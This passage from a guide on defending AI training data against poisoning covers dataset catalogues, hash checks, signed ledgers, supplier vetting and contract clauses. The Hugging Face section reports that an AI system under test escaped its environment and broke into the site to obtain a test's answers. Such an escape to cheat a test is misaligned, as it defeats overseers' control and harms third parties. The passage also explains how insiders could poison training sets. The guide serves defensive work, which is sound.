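| Approved | This exact version has passed its checks | The owner and a security reviewer together | Read it for the permitted uses |
| Suspended | Someone has a reason to doubt the data | Any member of the security team, alone | Start no new training; stop current training |
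| Retired | The company no longer wants to train on the data | The owner | Start no new training |

Approval takes two people because the owner usually wants the data and may be working to a deadline. Suspension takes only one because waiting for a second signature could allow another training run to begin. An unnecessary suspension may delay work by a day, which is normally less disruptive than retraining a model. Lifting a suspension should require the same two people as the original approval.

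Quarantine also protects the company's computers. Some datasets come with code that runs when software loads them, and a badly designed loader can let a malicious file run commands even when the dataset isn't supposed to contain code. Staff should open new data only on a machine that has no passwords for other systems and no connection to them.

A new version of a dataset should get a new entry and go through the checks again, even if the supplier says it only corrected spelling mistakes. The company can shorten these checks by examining the differences between the two versions. It should never replace the hash in an approved entry, because the old test results would then appear to apply to untested data.

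The company should keep retired catalogue entries for as long as any model trained on the data is in service. A supplier may report in 2028 that one of its contractors was dishonest in 2026, and the company will then need to identify which models were trained on that contractor's work.

### Making the training software check the catalogue

People under pressure forget to consult a list, so the training software should consult it for them. The check can work as follows.

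1. An engineer who starts a training run names catalogue entries instead of files or web addresses.
2. The software looks up each entry and confirms that its state is "approved" and that its permitted uses cover this model.
3. It copies the files to storage that nobody can edit, then hashes them and compares the results with the entry.
4. If everything matches, the run begins and reads only from that storage. If anything doesn't match, the run stops and the software alerts the security team.
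5. The software records the entries, the hashes, its own settings and the identity of the resulting model.

Copying files before hashing them prevents an intruder from changing them between the check and their use. This could happen if the software checked files in shared storage and read them an hour later.

The software's settings belong in the record because they can change what a model learns. Cesarano and Monperrus note that changing the rules that route data through a pipeline can alter a training set even when its sources stay the same. An insider who can edit those rules might not need to change an approved file. They could, for example, make the software read one contractor's 1,250 conversations twenty times.

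At 500 megabytes a second, a computer would hash 50,000 conversations of about 4 kilobytes each in less than half a second. A 10-terabyte pretraining collection would take about five and a half hours at that speed, but several machines can share the work.

None of this stops a researcher from training a model on a separate machine. The company can catch this at release by refusing to deploy any model that lacks a complete record from the fifth step. This would also enforce the FINOS ban on unvetted data in production.

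Retrieval collections need a different arrangement. Cesarano and Monperrus contrast training datasets, which stay fixed at the version used in the run, with retrieval collections, which companies often update while the model is running. A company can't approve a final hash for a collection that gains documents every hour, so it can instead approve a source with conditions on who may add documents, hash each document as it arrives, and keep old versions so that staff can remove a bad addition.

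A matching hash proves that the model will learn from the data the company approved. If that data was already poisoned, the hash will still match and the software will load it.

### A signed record of changes

Attackers may target the catalogue itself, because anyone who can edit it could replace a hash, mark a suspended dataset as approved or delete the evidence of an earlier change. The NSA and its partners recommend keeping provenance in a signed, append-only ledger, which people can add to but not rewrite. They also recommend that the original data carry a digital signature and that whoever makes a later revision sign it.

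A common way to build such a ledger is to chain the records together. Each new record includes the hash of the previous record, and the person making the change signs the whole record. For the example purchase, record 1 might cover the delivery, record 2 the test results and record 3 the approval. If someone later edits the test results in record 2, its hash will no longer match the one stored in record 3, and the signature on record 2 will fail verification.

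An administrator who controls the ledger and the signing keys could still rewrite every record after the first. To make this detectable, the company can regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the administrator's control, such as an auditor. A forged ledger would then not match the auditor's hash. Staff should also keep their own signing keys, since a shared key shows only that somebody on the team made a change.

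The NSA and its partners recommend storing any permanently altered item, such as a cropped picture, as a new entry with a description of the change. They also recommend that software verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they advise aborting the training and auditing the whole database. A full audit is expensive for a company with a large collection, but an unexplained failure could mean that someone has changed data anywhere in it.

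An append-only database conflicts with the need to delete data, for example when a licence ends. The agencies accept that organisations may have to remove old material. A company can delete the data but keep the ledger's record of the data's hash, source and dates. That record is enough to show later which models used the data.

Signatures make it possible to trace a change to a person or a stolen key, but they don't show that the data is clean. The same is true of a supplier's signature on a delivery.

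### How catalogues fail

A catalogue entry for Wikipedia should identify one dated snapshot, its hash and who checked it. The most basic mistake is to approve a whole website, such as Wikipedia or a news site, because that covers everything anyone will ever publish there, including a page edited an hour before the download. The NSA and its partners describe choosing which domains to trust as an "ad-hoc and insufficient" defence for web-crawled data, and advise using only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.

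Fixing the version of a source also excludes anything published later. A company that wants its model to know about recent events needs new snapshots and has to approve each one. It might take a snapshot every three months instead of every day, which would leave time to check it but make the model slightly out of date.

Entries also go out of date. Even if a file stays the same, its supplier may change owners, its licence may expire or researchers may discover a problem with the data. If the company reviews entries every six months, a change that happens at a random time goes unnoticed for three months on average and for nearly six at worst. HITRUST separately requires organisations to monitor their AI datasets for suspicious manipulation at least once a month, which should catch altered files sooner but won't reveal that the supplier has hired a different annotation agency. The company therefore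 needs to decide which events require an immediate review and get the supplier to promise to report them.

A missed review should have a consequence, such as the catalogue software suspending any entry whose review is 30 days late. Engineers who want to use the data will then soon contact the entry's owner. Otherwise, the company may keep training for years on data whose approval nobody remembers.

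Exceptions are hard to control because many are reasonable. For example, a manager may let a dataset skip quarantine on Friday because a team needs it for a demonstration on Monday. If the demonstration goes well, the model may go into service without anyone having checked that data. Each exception should name one dataset, one model and an expiry date, after which the software blocks use of the data and release of the model. The company should also count its exceptions. If 12 of its 30 training runs in three months used one, the approval process is probably too slow, and staff will keep avoiding it until someone speeds it up.

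### Hugging Face in 2026

A trusted host can also change after a company has approved its data. Hugging Face is the main public site for sharing AI models and data, and NVIDIA counts 500,000 datasets and more than 3 million models on it. Many people upload them, so the site's reputation is little help in judging any particular file. Cesarano and Monperrus cite researchers who found about a hundred models there in February 2024 containing malicious code that ran on any machine that loaded them.

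In July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face's own systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes data on the site. The intruder was an AI system that OpenAI had been testing. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that the system had escaped its test environment and was trying to obtain the answers to a cyber security test.

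Anyone who had trained on data from Hugging Face urgently needed to know whether the intruder had altered it. On 16 July, the company disclosed unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several of its services' credentials. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). In a later account, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the company said that the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test, and that no other customer-facing datasets were affected.

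There is no public evidence that the intruder altered a hosted dataset, but this conclusion relies on the company's own investigation, which has limits. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the company found no database changes made from the machines it examined, which does not prove that the intruder was unable to make any. The apparent motive makes widespread poisoning unlikely, since altering strangers' training data would not have helped with the test. An intruder who wanted to poison models might have tried to alter datasets with the same access.

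A company whose catalogue recorded each dataset's hash before July could check for itself whether the files had changed, by downloading the same version again and comparing hashes. A match would show that the new download was identical to the data the company had approved. If the hashes differed, the company should suspend the entry until it found an explanation, such as an update by the dataset's author. Models trained before the break-in on a stored copy would not be affected by any changes to the files on the site.

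A company that had approved Hugging Face as a whole would have no earlier hashes to compare. It could ask the creators of its most important datasets for hashes of their own copies, starting with data for models that can act without approval. For the rest, it would have to rely on Hugging Face's findings.

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and says the site will remain an open platform. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that NVIDIA expects the purchase to close in the first half of 2027, and that the US Justice Department has asked whether owning the site would give NVIDIA control of a main channel for distributing AI.

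The purchase of the site raises a question about competition, and nothing about the deal suggests that anyone will tamper with data. But a new owner may change the terms of use, which staff can access stored files or how the site handles old versions. Companies should review their catalogue entries for data on the site when the deal closes, even if the next scheduled review is months away. Before then, they can copy each approved dataset to their own storage, if the licence allows it, and train only from those copies.

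## Vetting a data supplier before buying

A hash identifies the exact file that was approved, but it can't show whether the people who made the file were careful or honest. An organisation buying data can question those people, and should do so before paying, while the supplier still wants the sale.

### The "know your supplier" approach

Banks must identify their customers before opening an account. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025), a report from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, applies the same idea to companies that provide data and calls it "know your supplier". The buyer investigates who owns the supplier, whether the supplier has malicious intentions and whether others could pressure it. The buyer also checks how the supplier protects its data and handles risks from its own suppliers.

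AI data shares many risks with other data, and the report recommends familiar measures against them, such as access controls, monitoring and encryption. But the Atlantic Council found that access controls and encryption don't adequately address poisoning, and that the data itself needs to be filtered.

A supplier can give excellent answers about passwords and encryption without addressing the risk of a dishonest annotator. Access controls keep out people who have no permission to edit the data, but annotators need that permission to do their job. Encryption protects mislabelled records as well as it protects good ones.

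*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) suggests similarly named "know your customer" rules, which would make data vendors verify who is buying certain datasets and tell the government. These rules are meant to keep dangerous material away from the wrong developers, and would not protect a developer from a bad vendor.

### Seven checks

The checks below start with those that take the least effort, so a buyer who gets a bad answer early can skip the rest.

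| Check | Evidence to ask for | Answer that should stop the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ownership and control | Company registration; names of controlling owners, main investors and largest customers | The supplier won't name its owners, or one of them has a clear interest in harming the buyer |
| 2. How it obtains the data | A written account of each batch's collection, with sample permission forms and payment records | It can't explain where some of the records came from |
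| 3. Who can edit records | A list of accounts with editing rights; the change history of ten records that the buyer picks | People share accounts, or can change records without leaving a trace |
| 4. Annotators | Identity checks, qualification tests, and error rates for each annotator | It can't tell which annotator labelled which record |
| 5. Subcontractors and AI models | The name of every company involved, and the name and version of every model that wrote or labelled records | It refuses to name them or doesn't know |
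| 6. Storage and delivery | A live demonstration of who can open the files; a list of hashes sent separately from the data | Strangers can edit the files through a public link |
| 7. Past incidents | A written list of breaches, tampering and bad batches, with the investigation reports; two customers to call | It denies an incident that is on public record, or had a breach and never checked whether anyone changed its data |

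Most of these answers should delay the purchase only until the supplier fixes the problem. A lie should end it, because the buyer has to take many of the supplier's other answers on trust.

A supplier's ownership and customers can change quickly. Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, was holding confidential training material for Google and xAI weeks after their competitor Meta had invested $14 billion in it, according to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document* (Ticong, 2025). Large customers matter too, because a supplier may find it hard to refuse a client that provides much of its income. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, is planning an Asian office in 2027 and hopes to win more clients in the region, including Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI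 Training Data Grows*. Neither case suggests tampering, but a buyer that checked ownership and customers two years ago should check again before its next order.

For the second and third checks, the buyer should choose the records itself. A supplier can prepare a tidy history for one example, but would find it much harder to invent histories for ten records the buyer picked that morning.

Annotators need the closest attention, because a supplier's description of its workforce may not match the people who did the work. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* reports that, according to leaked documents, Scale AI's "expert" programmes hired in bulk without proper vetting. It also cites a year-long investigation by Africa Uncensored, which found that highly qualified recruits around the world sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal pay. A record of who labelled each item is therefore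 better evidence than a list of impressive CVs, provided that the supplier has checked that the person doing the work is the person it hired.

Supervision should include having a second person relabel a random sample of each contractor's conversations without seeing the first label. In the example purchase, each of the 40 contractors labels 1,250 conversations. If one of them deliberately mislabels 90, a random sample of 20 has about a 78% chance of including at least one of the 90. Sampling 50 per contractor raises the chance to about 98% and means relabelling 2,000 conversations, or 4% of the delivery. One wrong label looks like an accident, so the supplier has to track each contractor's errors over time. Relabelling also won't catch a poisoned conversation whose label looks right.

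The fifth check must cover AI models that the supplier never meant to use. Futurism describes internal documents, obtained by the magazine Inc., about a Scale AI programme that was supposed to have experts train Google's AI between March 2023 and April 2024. Contributors filled it with "spam", including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a GPT model. A buyer should ask how the supplier detects AI-written text, because any poison in the training of the model that wrote it could pass into the purchased data.

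### Questions from the health-sector guide

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) includes a questionnaire of 101 questions for hospitals that buy AI products. The council is a coalition of private US health care organisations. The guide doesn't cover AI that an organisation develops itself, so a company buying data for its own model has to adapt the questions. Many, such as those about medical device approval, don't apply. The table rewrites the most useful ones for a dataset.

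| Subject of the question in the guide | Version for a data supplier |
|---|---|
| Who has access to the customer's data, including subcontractors | Who can change these records before delivery, including subcontractors' staff? |
| What data trained the model | Who wrote each batch of records, and how did you get them? |
| Whether the vendor can trace data from source to output | Can you trace a record we choose from its author to the delivered file? |
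| What controls prevent poisoning | What would reveal an annotator who mislabels one subject on purpose? |
| How the vendor governs synthetic data | Which models wrote, rewrote or labelled any of these records? |
| How the vendor evaluates and monitors its own vendors | How did you check the labelling agency, and when did you last do it? |
| Whether the vendor keeps activity logs | Can an administrator delete or edit the log of changes? |

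The poisoning question needs the most rewriting. In the original, the vendor has to describe how it validates inputs, resists adversarial attacks and monitors for anomalies. A data supplier could answer by describing its malware scanner without telling the buyer anything about its annotators.

The guide recommends essential questions for all vendors, an enhanced set for systems of medium or high impact, and a comprehensive set for critical systems, such as AI that controls a ventilator. It doesn't assign the 101 questions to these sets. For data, the essential questions could cover where the records came from, who could change them, whether each one carries an annotator's number, and what has gone wrong before. The enhanced set could cover all seven checks, and the comprehensive set could add interviews with subcontractors and an independent examination of the data.

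The guide also advises small and rural organisations to concentrate on the essential questions, and large ones to use the comprehensive set for high-risk systems. This takes account of limited staff time, but an attacker can do as much damage through a small company's model as through a large one's. The assistant that issues refunds without approval resembles one of the guide's examples of high impact, software that automatically denies claims it flags as fraudulent. The assistant's owner should therefore use at least the enhanced set, even if the company has only 30 employees. If the company can't manage that, it could limit the assistant's power by having an employee approve each refund.

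### Leaks and tampering at data suppliers

Reported incidents at data suppliers in 2025 and 2026 mostly involve theft, exposed files and poor work. A leak harms the supplier's customers and workers, but it doesn't change what a model learns. An incident is relevant to poisoning if the same weakness would have let someone alter the data.

The largest case began in March 2026, when a hacking group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, free software that connects applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys before it was found and removed within hours. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed it was among thousands of companies affected. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its database of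 AI incidents, puts the total at more than 2,500 organisations.

Another hacking group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor and published samples, which appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It is unconfirmed whether the group also took customers' datasets. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, writes that outsiders don't know how much annotated data leaked, and that the stolen material was allegedly on sale for $1 million. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

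Nolan describes theft from Mercor and mentions no altered dataset. That is some reassurance, but a poisoner would keep quiet about changing the data, unlike thieves, who advertise what they have stolen. Stolen access keys may let an intruder write files as well as read them, depending on how the supplier set them up. A Mercor customer would want to know whether the company had compared its datasets with copies or hashes made before March.

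The stolen material could also weaken later checks on annotators. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the breach appears to include identity documents together with recordings of faces and voices. Someone could use these to pass an online identity check under a qualified expert's name. Suppliers that rely on a scanned passport and a short video call should add a check that an impostor is less likely to pass, such as contacting a former employer directly for a reference.

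In June 2025, Business Insider found confidential Scale AI training documents for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone could open, and Ticong reports that some were editable. If a stranger had tampered with the instructions that tell annotators how to label, honest annotators might have produced bad labels. Such an attack would take unusually little effort, since one edit could affect thousands of records. Open access alone doesn't show that anyone tampered with the documents.

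*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, led to tampering at Cursor, a maker of programming tools. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to some of its cloud storage, which held records of what Cursor's coding agents had done. In autumn 2026, somebody used the key and found other passwords in those records. The passwords led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's extension store for its users. Fireworks is not a data supplier, but a similar breach at a labelling company could lead to tampered training data.

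Vetting would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. Anyone could have found the Scale AI documents in a minute by opening a project link without logging in. A paid trial batch, marked by the buyer's own specialists, would probably have exposed the gibberish. The problem at Mercor would have been harder to spot. A list of its software would have included LiteLLM, but thousands of companies used it, and before March a buyer had no obvious reason to object. It would have been more useful to ask what an intruder could reach with one stolen key, and whether that included permission to change datasets.

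### Declarations, audits and independent checks

In their May 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners advise buyers to "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate from dataset and model providers that their systems are free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier can sign it honestly without ever having checked for poisoned data, or after missing poison that a contractor hid well.

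The agencies ask more of curators, the people who assemble and publish datasets. Curators should be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. No one could know this for a large collection. If a dataset is a list of links to images, even a correct certificate would not cover images that changed after publication, unless the curator had also published hashes of the originals.

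A declaration is more useful when the supplier has to describe how it checked the data. The NSA and its partners say that curators should ideally attest to their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. They also call filtering a best-effort endeavour and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods. A buyer can still insist that the declaration identify the files by hash, give the date of the search and state what the supplier looked for and found. The contract can then make the declaration a warranty, so that the supplier is liable if it is false.

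A general security audit provides independent evidence about a supplier. In a SOC 2 report, an auditor assesses a service company's controls. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and companies can be certified to it. Both deal mainly with how a company protects its systems and information. They are worth having because an intruder in the supplier's storage could poison a dataset, but an auditor can approve the controls without checking whether the data is labelled correctly.

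The certificates can also be poor evidence of security. LiteLLM had both, but Strike Graph, which sells compliance services, notes that they came from Delve Technologies, a start-up already involved in a separate scandal. A buyer should look up who issued a certificate and ask for the full report. It should also check that the audit covered the system where annotators work, since a certificate for the head office network doesn't cover a labelling platform run by an agency.

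In an independent check of the dataset, someone the supplier doesn't pay examines the files that the buyer will receive. The examiner relabels a random sample without seeing the original labels, traces some records back to their authors, searches for odd patterns and records a hash of the files with the findings. Of the three kinds of evidence, only this one can reveal that the data itself is bad. It costs the most, and suppliers may resist showing the whole dataset before payment. The check can miss a backdoor, and some poison survives filtering.

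When buying a small amount of data to train a drafting tool, a detailed declaration from the supplier is probably enough. If the data will train a model that can spend money or run commands, the buyer should pay for an independent check, even when the supplier's certificates are in order.

### When there is nobody to question

The supplier of an open dataset, a web crawl or an anonymous upload can't fill in a questionnaire, and most of the seven checks would rule out buying from them. An organisation that applied the checks literally would never use public data. It can instead ask less about the people who supplied the data, examine the files more closely and limit how it uses them.

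Open datasets with named maintainers come closest to having a normal supplier. The maintainers have often published how they collected the data, and users report faults in public. A buyer should look for a hash of every item and a list of people who can approve changes. The NSA and its partners also advise curators to periodically re-download the material their datasets link to, and to remove or flag anything that has changed. Buyers should be as cautious with a dataset whose maintainers last did this in 2023, or never did, as they would be with a crawl.

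When a marketplace lists somebody else's dataset, the buyer has to vet the person or company that made it. Hausenloy and colleagues class Kaggle and AWS Data Exchange as data vendors, alongside companies such as Scale AI and Getty Images, but marketplaces can be less accountable than they look.

Until some kind of trust infrastructure exists, the agencies don't recommend web-crawled datasets for organisations that lack the resources for due diligence. Few small companies could examine a crawl properly, so the agencies are in effect advising them not to use crawls. Most could follow this advice, since they fine-tune other developers' models and don't need a crawl of their own. They would still inherit whatever those developers collected from the web, so they should ask the developers about their web data.

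An anonymous upload has no maintainer with a reputation to lose, and a large number of downloads shows only that it is popular. If the upload is a copy of a dataset that a university or company also publishes, the organisation should get the original instead. Otherwise, a reasonable rule is to use an anonymous dataset for fine-tuning only if staff can read all of it, and never for a model that acts without approval. At two minutes each, reading 1,000 examples takes about 33 hours, which is feasible, but reading 50,000 would take almost a year of one person's working time.

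### Scoring the example purchase

Suppose the company vets Tarnbrook Data, the invented supplier of the 50,000 conversations, in October 2026, before signing the $200,000 licence. The company scores each check 2 if it has seen convincing evidence, 1 if the evidence is partial or it has only the supplier's word, and 0 if the answer should stop the purchase. Higher scores are better, unlike in the risk ranking.

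| Check | What the company found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control | Two founders own the company, and the public register agrees | 2 |
| How it obtains the data | Permission forms and payment records exist for all ten conversations the buyer picked | 2 |
| Who can edit records | Six employees, each with their own account, but one administrator can delete the log | 1 |
| Annotators | The agency checked identities, but the files don't show who labelled what | 0 |
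| Subcontractors and AI models | Tarnbrook names the agency and the hosting company; it bans chatbots but doesn't check for them | 1 |
| Storage and delivery | Links don't open without a login, and hashes will arrive separately | 2 |
| Past incidents | Tarnbrook reports none; one customer confirms this for its own orders | 1 |

The supplier scored 9 out of 14, but the company shouldn't buy from it because one check scored zero. Even if every other check had scored 2, for a total of 12, the company still couldn't isolate one dishonest contractor's work. It should use totals only to compare suppliers that have no zeros.

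The company asks Tarnbrook to add a contractor number to every record. Tarnbrook agrees because the agency still has its work logs, and the score for annotators rises to 1. It goes no higher because nobody has relabelled a random sample. The company also asks for a daily copy of the change log until delivery, so that the administrator can't delete later entries without the company noticing.

A score of 10 points with no zeros means the company can go ahead on conditions. Because the assistant will issue refunds by itself, the company should also hire an outside specialist to relabel 50 conversations from each contractor before training begins. Assuming three minutes per conversation, the 2,000 conversations would take 100 hours. At $60 an hour, that would cost $6,000, or 3% of the price.

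## Writing the contract with a data supplier

In answer to a customer's questions, Tarnbrook has agreed to number its contractors and send a daily copy of its change log. The contract turns these promises into legal duties. It can also give the supplier a financial reason to take care and give the buyer the right to check the work.

A contract doesn't guarantee clean data. A contractor who wants to plant a backdoor has probably never seen the licence, and a court can award the buyer damages but can't remove the backdoor from a model. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, from the UK law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, warns that the buyer often has to retrain the model because it can't simply be patched. It therefore describes due diligence, audits and contract terms as a more realistic legal strategy than cleaning up after an incident.

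The sample wording below is for the example purchase, where "Data" means the 50,000 conversations. A lawyer should adapt it to the rest of the contract and the contract's governing law.

### What counts as tampering

Penningtons Manches Cooper count accidental corruption of training data as poisoning, which is broader than the usual meaning. If a warranty used this definition, Tarnbrook would break it with the first honest labelling mistake, and 50,000 hand-labelled conversations will contain many. But if the definition covered only malicious changes, the buyer would have to show what an unknown intruder intended. A two-part definition avoids both problems.

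> "Tampering" means adding, removing, changing or labelling a record (a) without the Supplier's authority, or (b) to make a model behave in a way that the labelling instructions are not meant to produce.

Part (a) covers an intruder, whatever the motive, and part (b) covers a contractor who abuses their permission to label the data. The contract can deal with honest mistakes separately by setting a maximum error rate.

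### Sources, generated text and changes

Much of what the buyer learned during vetting belongs in a schedule to the contract, so that a false answer becomes a breach.

> The Supplier has described in Schedule 1 the source, collection dates and processing steps of every batch of Data. The description is complete and accurate.

Tarnbrook may object that its methods are trade secrets. A duty of confidentiality should usually settle this, and the schedule can leave out commercial details such as what the volunteers earn. If Tarnbrook still refuses, an outside examiner could read the full description and tell the buyer only whether it matches the records.

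The contract should also limit text from AI models, since the buyer can't see what those models learned from.

> The Supplier shall forbid the use of AI models to write or label records, except the models and versions listed in Schedule 1, and shall carry out the detection measures in that schedule.

Under this wording, Tarnbrook doesn't promise that the conversations contain no generated text. It couldn't honestly do so, because it bans chatbots but doesn't check for them, and it will probably point out that no detector is reliable. It can promise particular measures, such as a labelling tool that blocks pasted text and a review of anyone who works implausibly fast.

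Schedule 1 is useful only while it remains true, so the supplier has to warn the buyer before it changes anything described there.

> The Supplier shall give the Buyer 30 days' written notice before changing a source, method, subcontractor or AI model. It shall not deliver data made in the new way until the Buyer agrees.

A supplier that hires labellers by the week can't wait a month to replace one who leaves. The buyer could accept new contractors without notice if they pass the same screening, but still require notice when the supplier changes its labelling agency. For a single delivery, the notice clause mostly prevents last-minute substitutions. It matters more when new data arrives every month and the buyer no longer closely checks each batch.

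### How much a warranty can promise

A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true, and it gives the buyer a claim if it isn't. The buyer would like Tarnbrook to promise that the data isn't poisoned, but Tarnbrook will reply, correctly, that it can't know this. The parties could choose among three kinds of warranty.

| Kind of warranty | Model wording | Risk that moves to the supplier | Could an honest supplier give it? |
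|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The Data contains no Tampering. | All tampering before delivery, including any that nobody could have found | Not as a statement of fact, though it might accept the risk for a higher price |
| Limited to knowledge | After reasonable enquiries, the Supplier's directors, project managers and labelling supervisors know of no Tampering in the Data. | Concealment, and failure to ask | Yes |
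| Limited to specified checks | The Supplier carried out the checks in Schedule 2 on the files listed there and has reported every result. | Checks that it skipped, did badly or misreported | Yes, if it keeps records |

The absolute warranty gives a supplier the strongest reason to prevent tampering. It also gives the supplier a reason to stay silent if it finds tampering later, because telling the buyer would mean admitting a breach. A supplier that signs it without hesitation may not have understood the promise, or may have too little money for a claim to matter.

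If a supplier warrants only that it knows of no poisoned data, it can avoid breaching the warranty by never checking. Adding the words "after reasonable enquiries" reduces this problem. So does naming the people whose knowledge counts, because a director in another city is unlikely to hear about a labeller's odd behaviour. The certificate that the NSA and its partners recommend covers only "known" compromised data, so it has the same weakness unless the buyer adds a duty to enquire.

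If the warranty covers specified checks, the buyer still bears the risk that the checks miss something, but it knows what the supplier did and can decide which checks to add. For Tarnbrook, Schedule 2 might require a second person to relabel 20 random conversations from each contractor without seeing the first label, and someone to trace 100 conversations back to the volunteers who wrote them.

The example company should ask for both limited warranties. It can also ask for an absolute warranty that the delivered files are identical to the ones Tarnbrook checked, since Tarnbrook controls this and can verify it with hashes. If the company wants Tarnbrook to bear more of the risk, the contract can require a refund if either party finds tampering within a year, regardless of fault. Tarnbrook can estimate the cost of this term and wouldn't have to claim something it doesn't know.

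### Security and the people who do the work

Suppliers usually prefer to promise "industry-standard security" because the term is vague enough that the parties could argue for months about what it requires. The buyer should instead name the few measures that matter most for protecting the data from tampering.

> Only people the Supplier has listed may change the Data, each using their own account and a two-step login. The Supplier shall record every change and send the Buyer a copy of the record each working day until delivery.

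The contract requires a daily copy of Tarnbrook's log because vetting found that an administrator can delete the log. Tarnbrook may complain that every customer wants different rules. If so, it could offer its existing controls where they achieve the same result, but the contract should still require the daily copy.

The labelling agency, not Tarnbrook, hires the contractors, so the contract has to say who screens them.

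> The Supplier shall ensure that everyone who writes or labels records has passed the identity and skills checks in Schedule 3 and does the work personally. Every record shall carry the number of the person who wrote or labelled it.

The agency may say that employment and privacy laws prevent it from handing over personal files, but the buyer doesn't need them. The agency can keep the identity documents and confirm the checks, while Tarnbrook and the buyer see only numbers. The buyer also avoids storing passports and face recordings like those that apparently leaked from Mercor.

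### Signed deliveries

Hashes and signatures connect the promises in the contract to particular files. Without them, a supplier could later say that a poisoned file was not the one it sent.

> The Supplier shall sign every file and send a signed list of hashes by a separate route. The Buyer shall check the files against the list and return a signed receipt within two working days.

Signing takes little effort, so the only serious objection is that a small supplier may lack the tools or knowledge to protect a signing key, which the buyer can help provide. The NSA and its partners encourage organisations to have trusted certificate authorities verify signatures. They also recommend signature standards that could withstand future quantum computers, which are mainly useful for signatures that someone may need to rely on many years from now.

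The receipt also protects Tarnbrook. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to state each party's responsibilities in their contracts, and the receipt marks when responsibility for protecting the files passes to the buyer. If the buyer's copy later differs from the signed list, the change happened in the buyer's systems.

### Audits, samples and limits on use

After the sale, a supplier has less reason to answer questions, so the buyer needs a contractual right to look.

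> Until 12 months after delivery, the Buyer or its examiner may relabel any sample it chooses, trace records to their authors, and inspect the systems and logs used to make the Data once a year and after any incident.

ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses*, a guide to negotiating AI contracts, has sample wording that gives the customer or its auditor access to documents, system logs and staff. Suppliers resist audits of unlimited frequency and scope, especially when they could expose proprietary details. The guide's compromise is a yearly audit limited to data use, training restrictions and security, which a third party acceptable to both sides may carry out. The guide's sentence on costs is a poor model for buyers because it makes the supplier pay unless the auditor finds a breach, in which case the supplier must reimburse the customer, so the supplier seems to pay either way. A fairer term would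 have the buyer pay unless the auditor finds a serious breach.

For a single delivery, the right to take samples is more useful than a yearly audit, because the audit might come after the model is in service. Relabelling samples also doesn't expose other customers' data, so Tarnbrook has less reason to refuse.

Other licence terms, which protect the seller's product, can accidentally block these checks. NVIDIA's standard data agreement for model training lets the recipient use its datasets only for internal training, and bans storing them for any other purpose or making them available to others. The seller Defined.ai's *Data License Agreement* allows commercial use of models trained on the data as long as the buyer doesn't make the data itself available. A strict reading of either agreement could prevent a buyer from sending a sample to an outside examiner, and NVIDIA's storage rule could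 also prevent a buyer from keeping a copy as evidence after training. The permitted uses should therefore include security testing, examination by outsiders who agree to confidentiality, and keeping one isolated copy while any model trained on the data is in service.

### Duties for subcontractors

The buyer has no contract with the agency that labels the conversations or the company that stores them. A flow-down clause requires Tarnbrook, the supplier, to impose on both the same duties it owes the buyer.

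> The Supplier shall put the duties on security, screening, AI models, incidents, records and audits into its written contracts with everyone who writes, labels or stores the Data. The Supplier is responsible to the Buyer for their work as if it had done the work itself.

Tarnbrook can negotiate with a labelling agency, but a large cloud storage company won't rewrite its terms for one customer. A reasonable compromise is to apply every duty to the agency and only the security duties to the storage company, relying on its standard terms where they are good enough. The second sentence of the clause should stay whatever the parties agree about the first, because without it Tarnbrook could blame the agency and the buyer might have no one to claim against.

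These duties can't bind the original publishers of free data. CDLA-Permissive-2.0, a common licence for open data, lets a company add to a dataset and share the result. The Linux Foundation's *Enabling Easier Collaboration on Open Data for AI and ML with CDLA-Permissive-2.0* explains that the only obligation when sharing is to make the licence text available with the data, including its disclaimer of warranties and liability. If Tarnbrook mixed such data into its product, it would have no promise from the publisher to pass on. It should list those records separately and either check them itself or tell the buyer it hasn't checked them.

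### Incidents and old records

An ordinary breach clause may cover only the theft of confidential information. If someone used a stolen password to change 200 labels and copied nothing, the supplier might conclude that it had nothing to report.

> The Supplier shall notify the Buyer within 48 hours of suspecting Tampering, or unauthorised access to the Data or to any system or account used to make it. The notice shall identify the affected files and the files the Supplier has since verified. This duty lasts as long as the Buyer uses a model trained on the Data.

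The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want suppliers, and the companies that supply them, to report incidents "upon discovery". The buyer needs to hear of a suspected incident so that it can stop any training run while the supplier investigates. A supplier will prefer to wait until it has confirmed the facts, because it could lose customers over a false alarm. The contract can make early notice easier by keeping it confidential, allowing it to be brief and stating that it is not an admission of fault.

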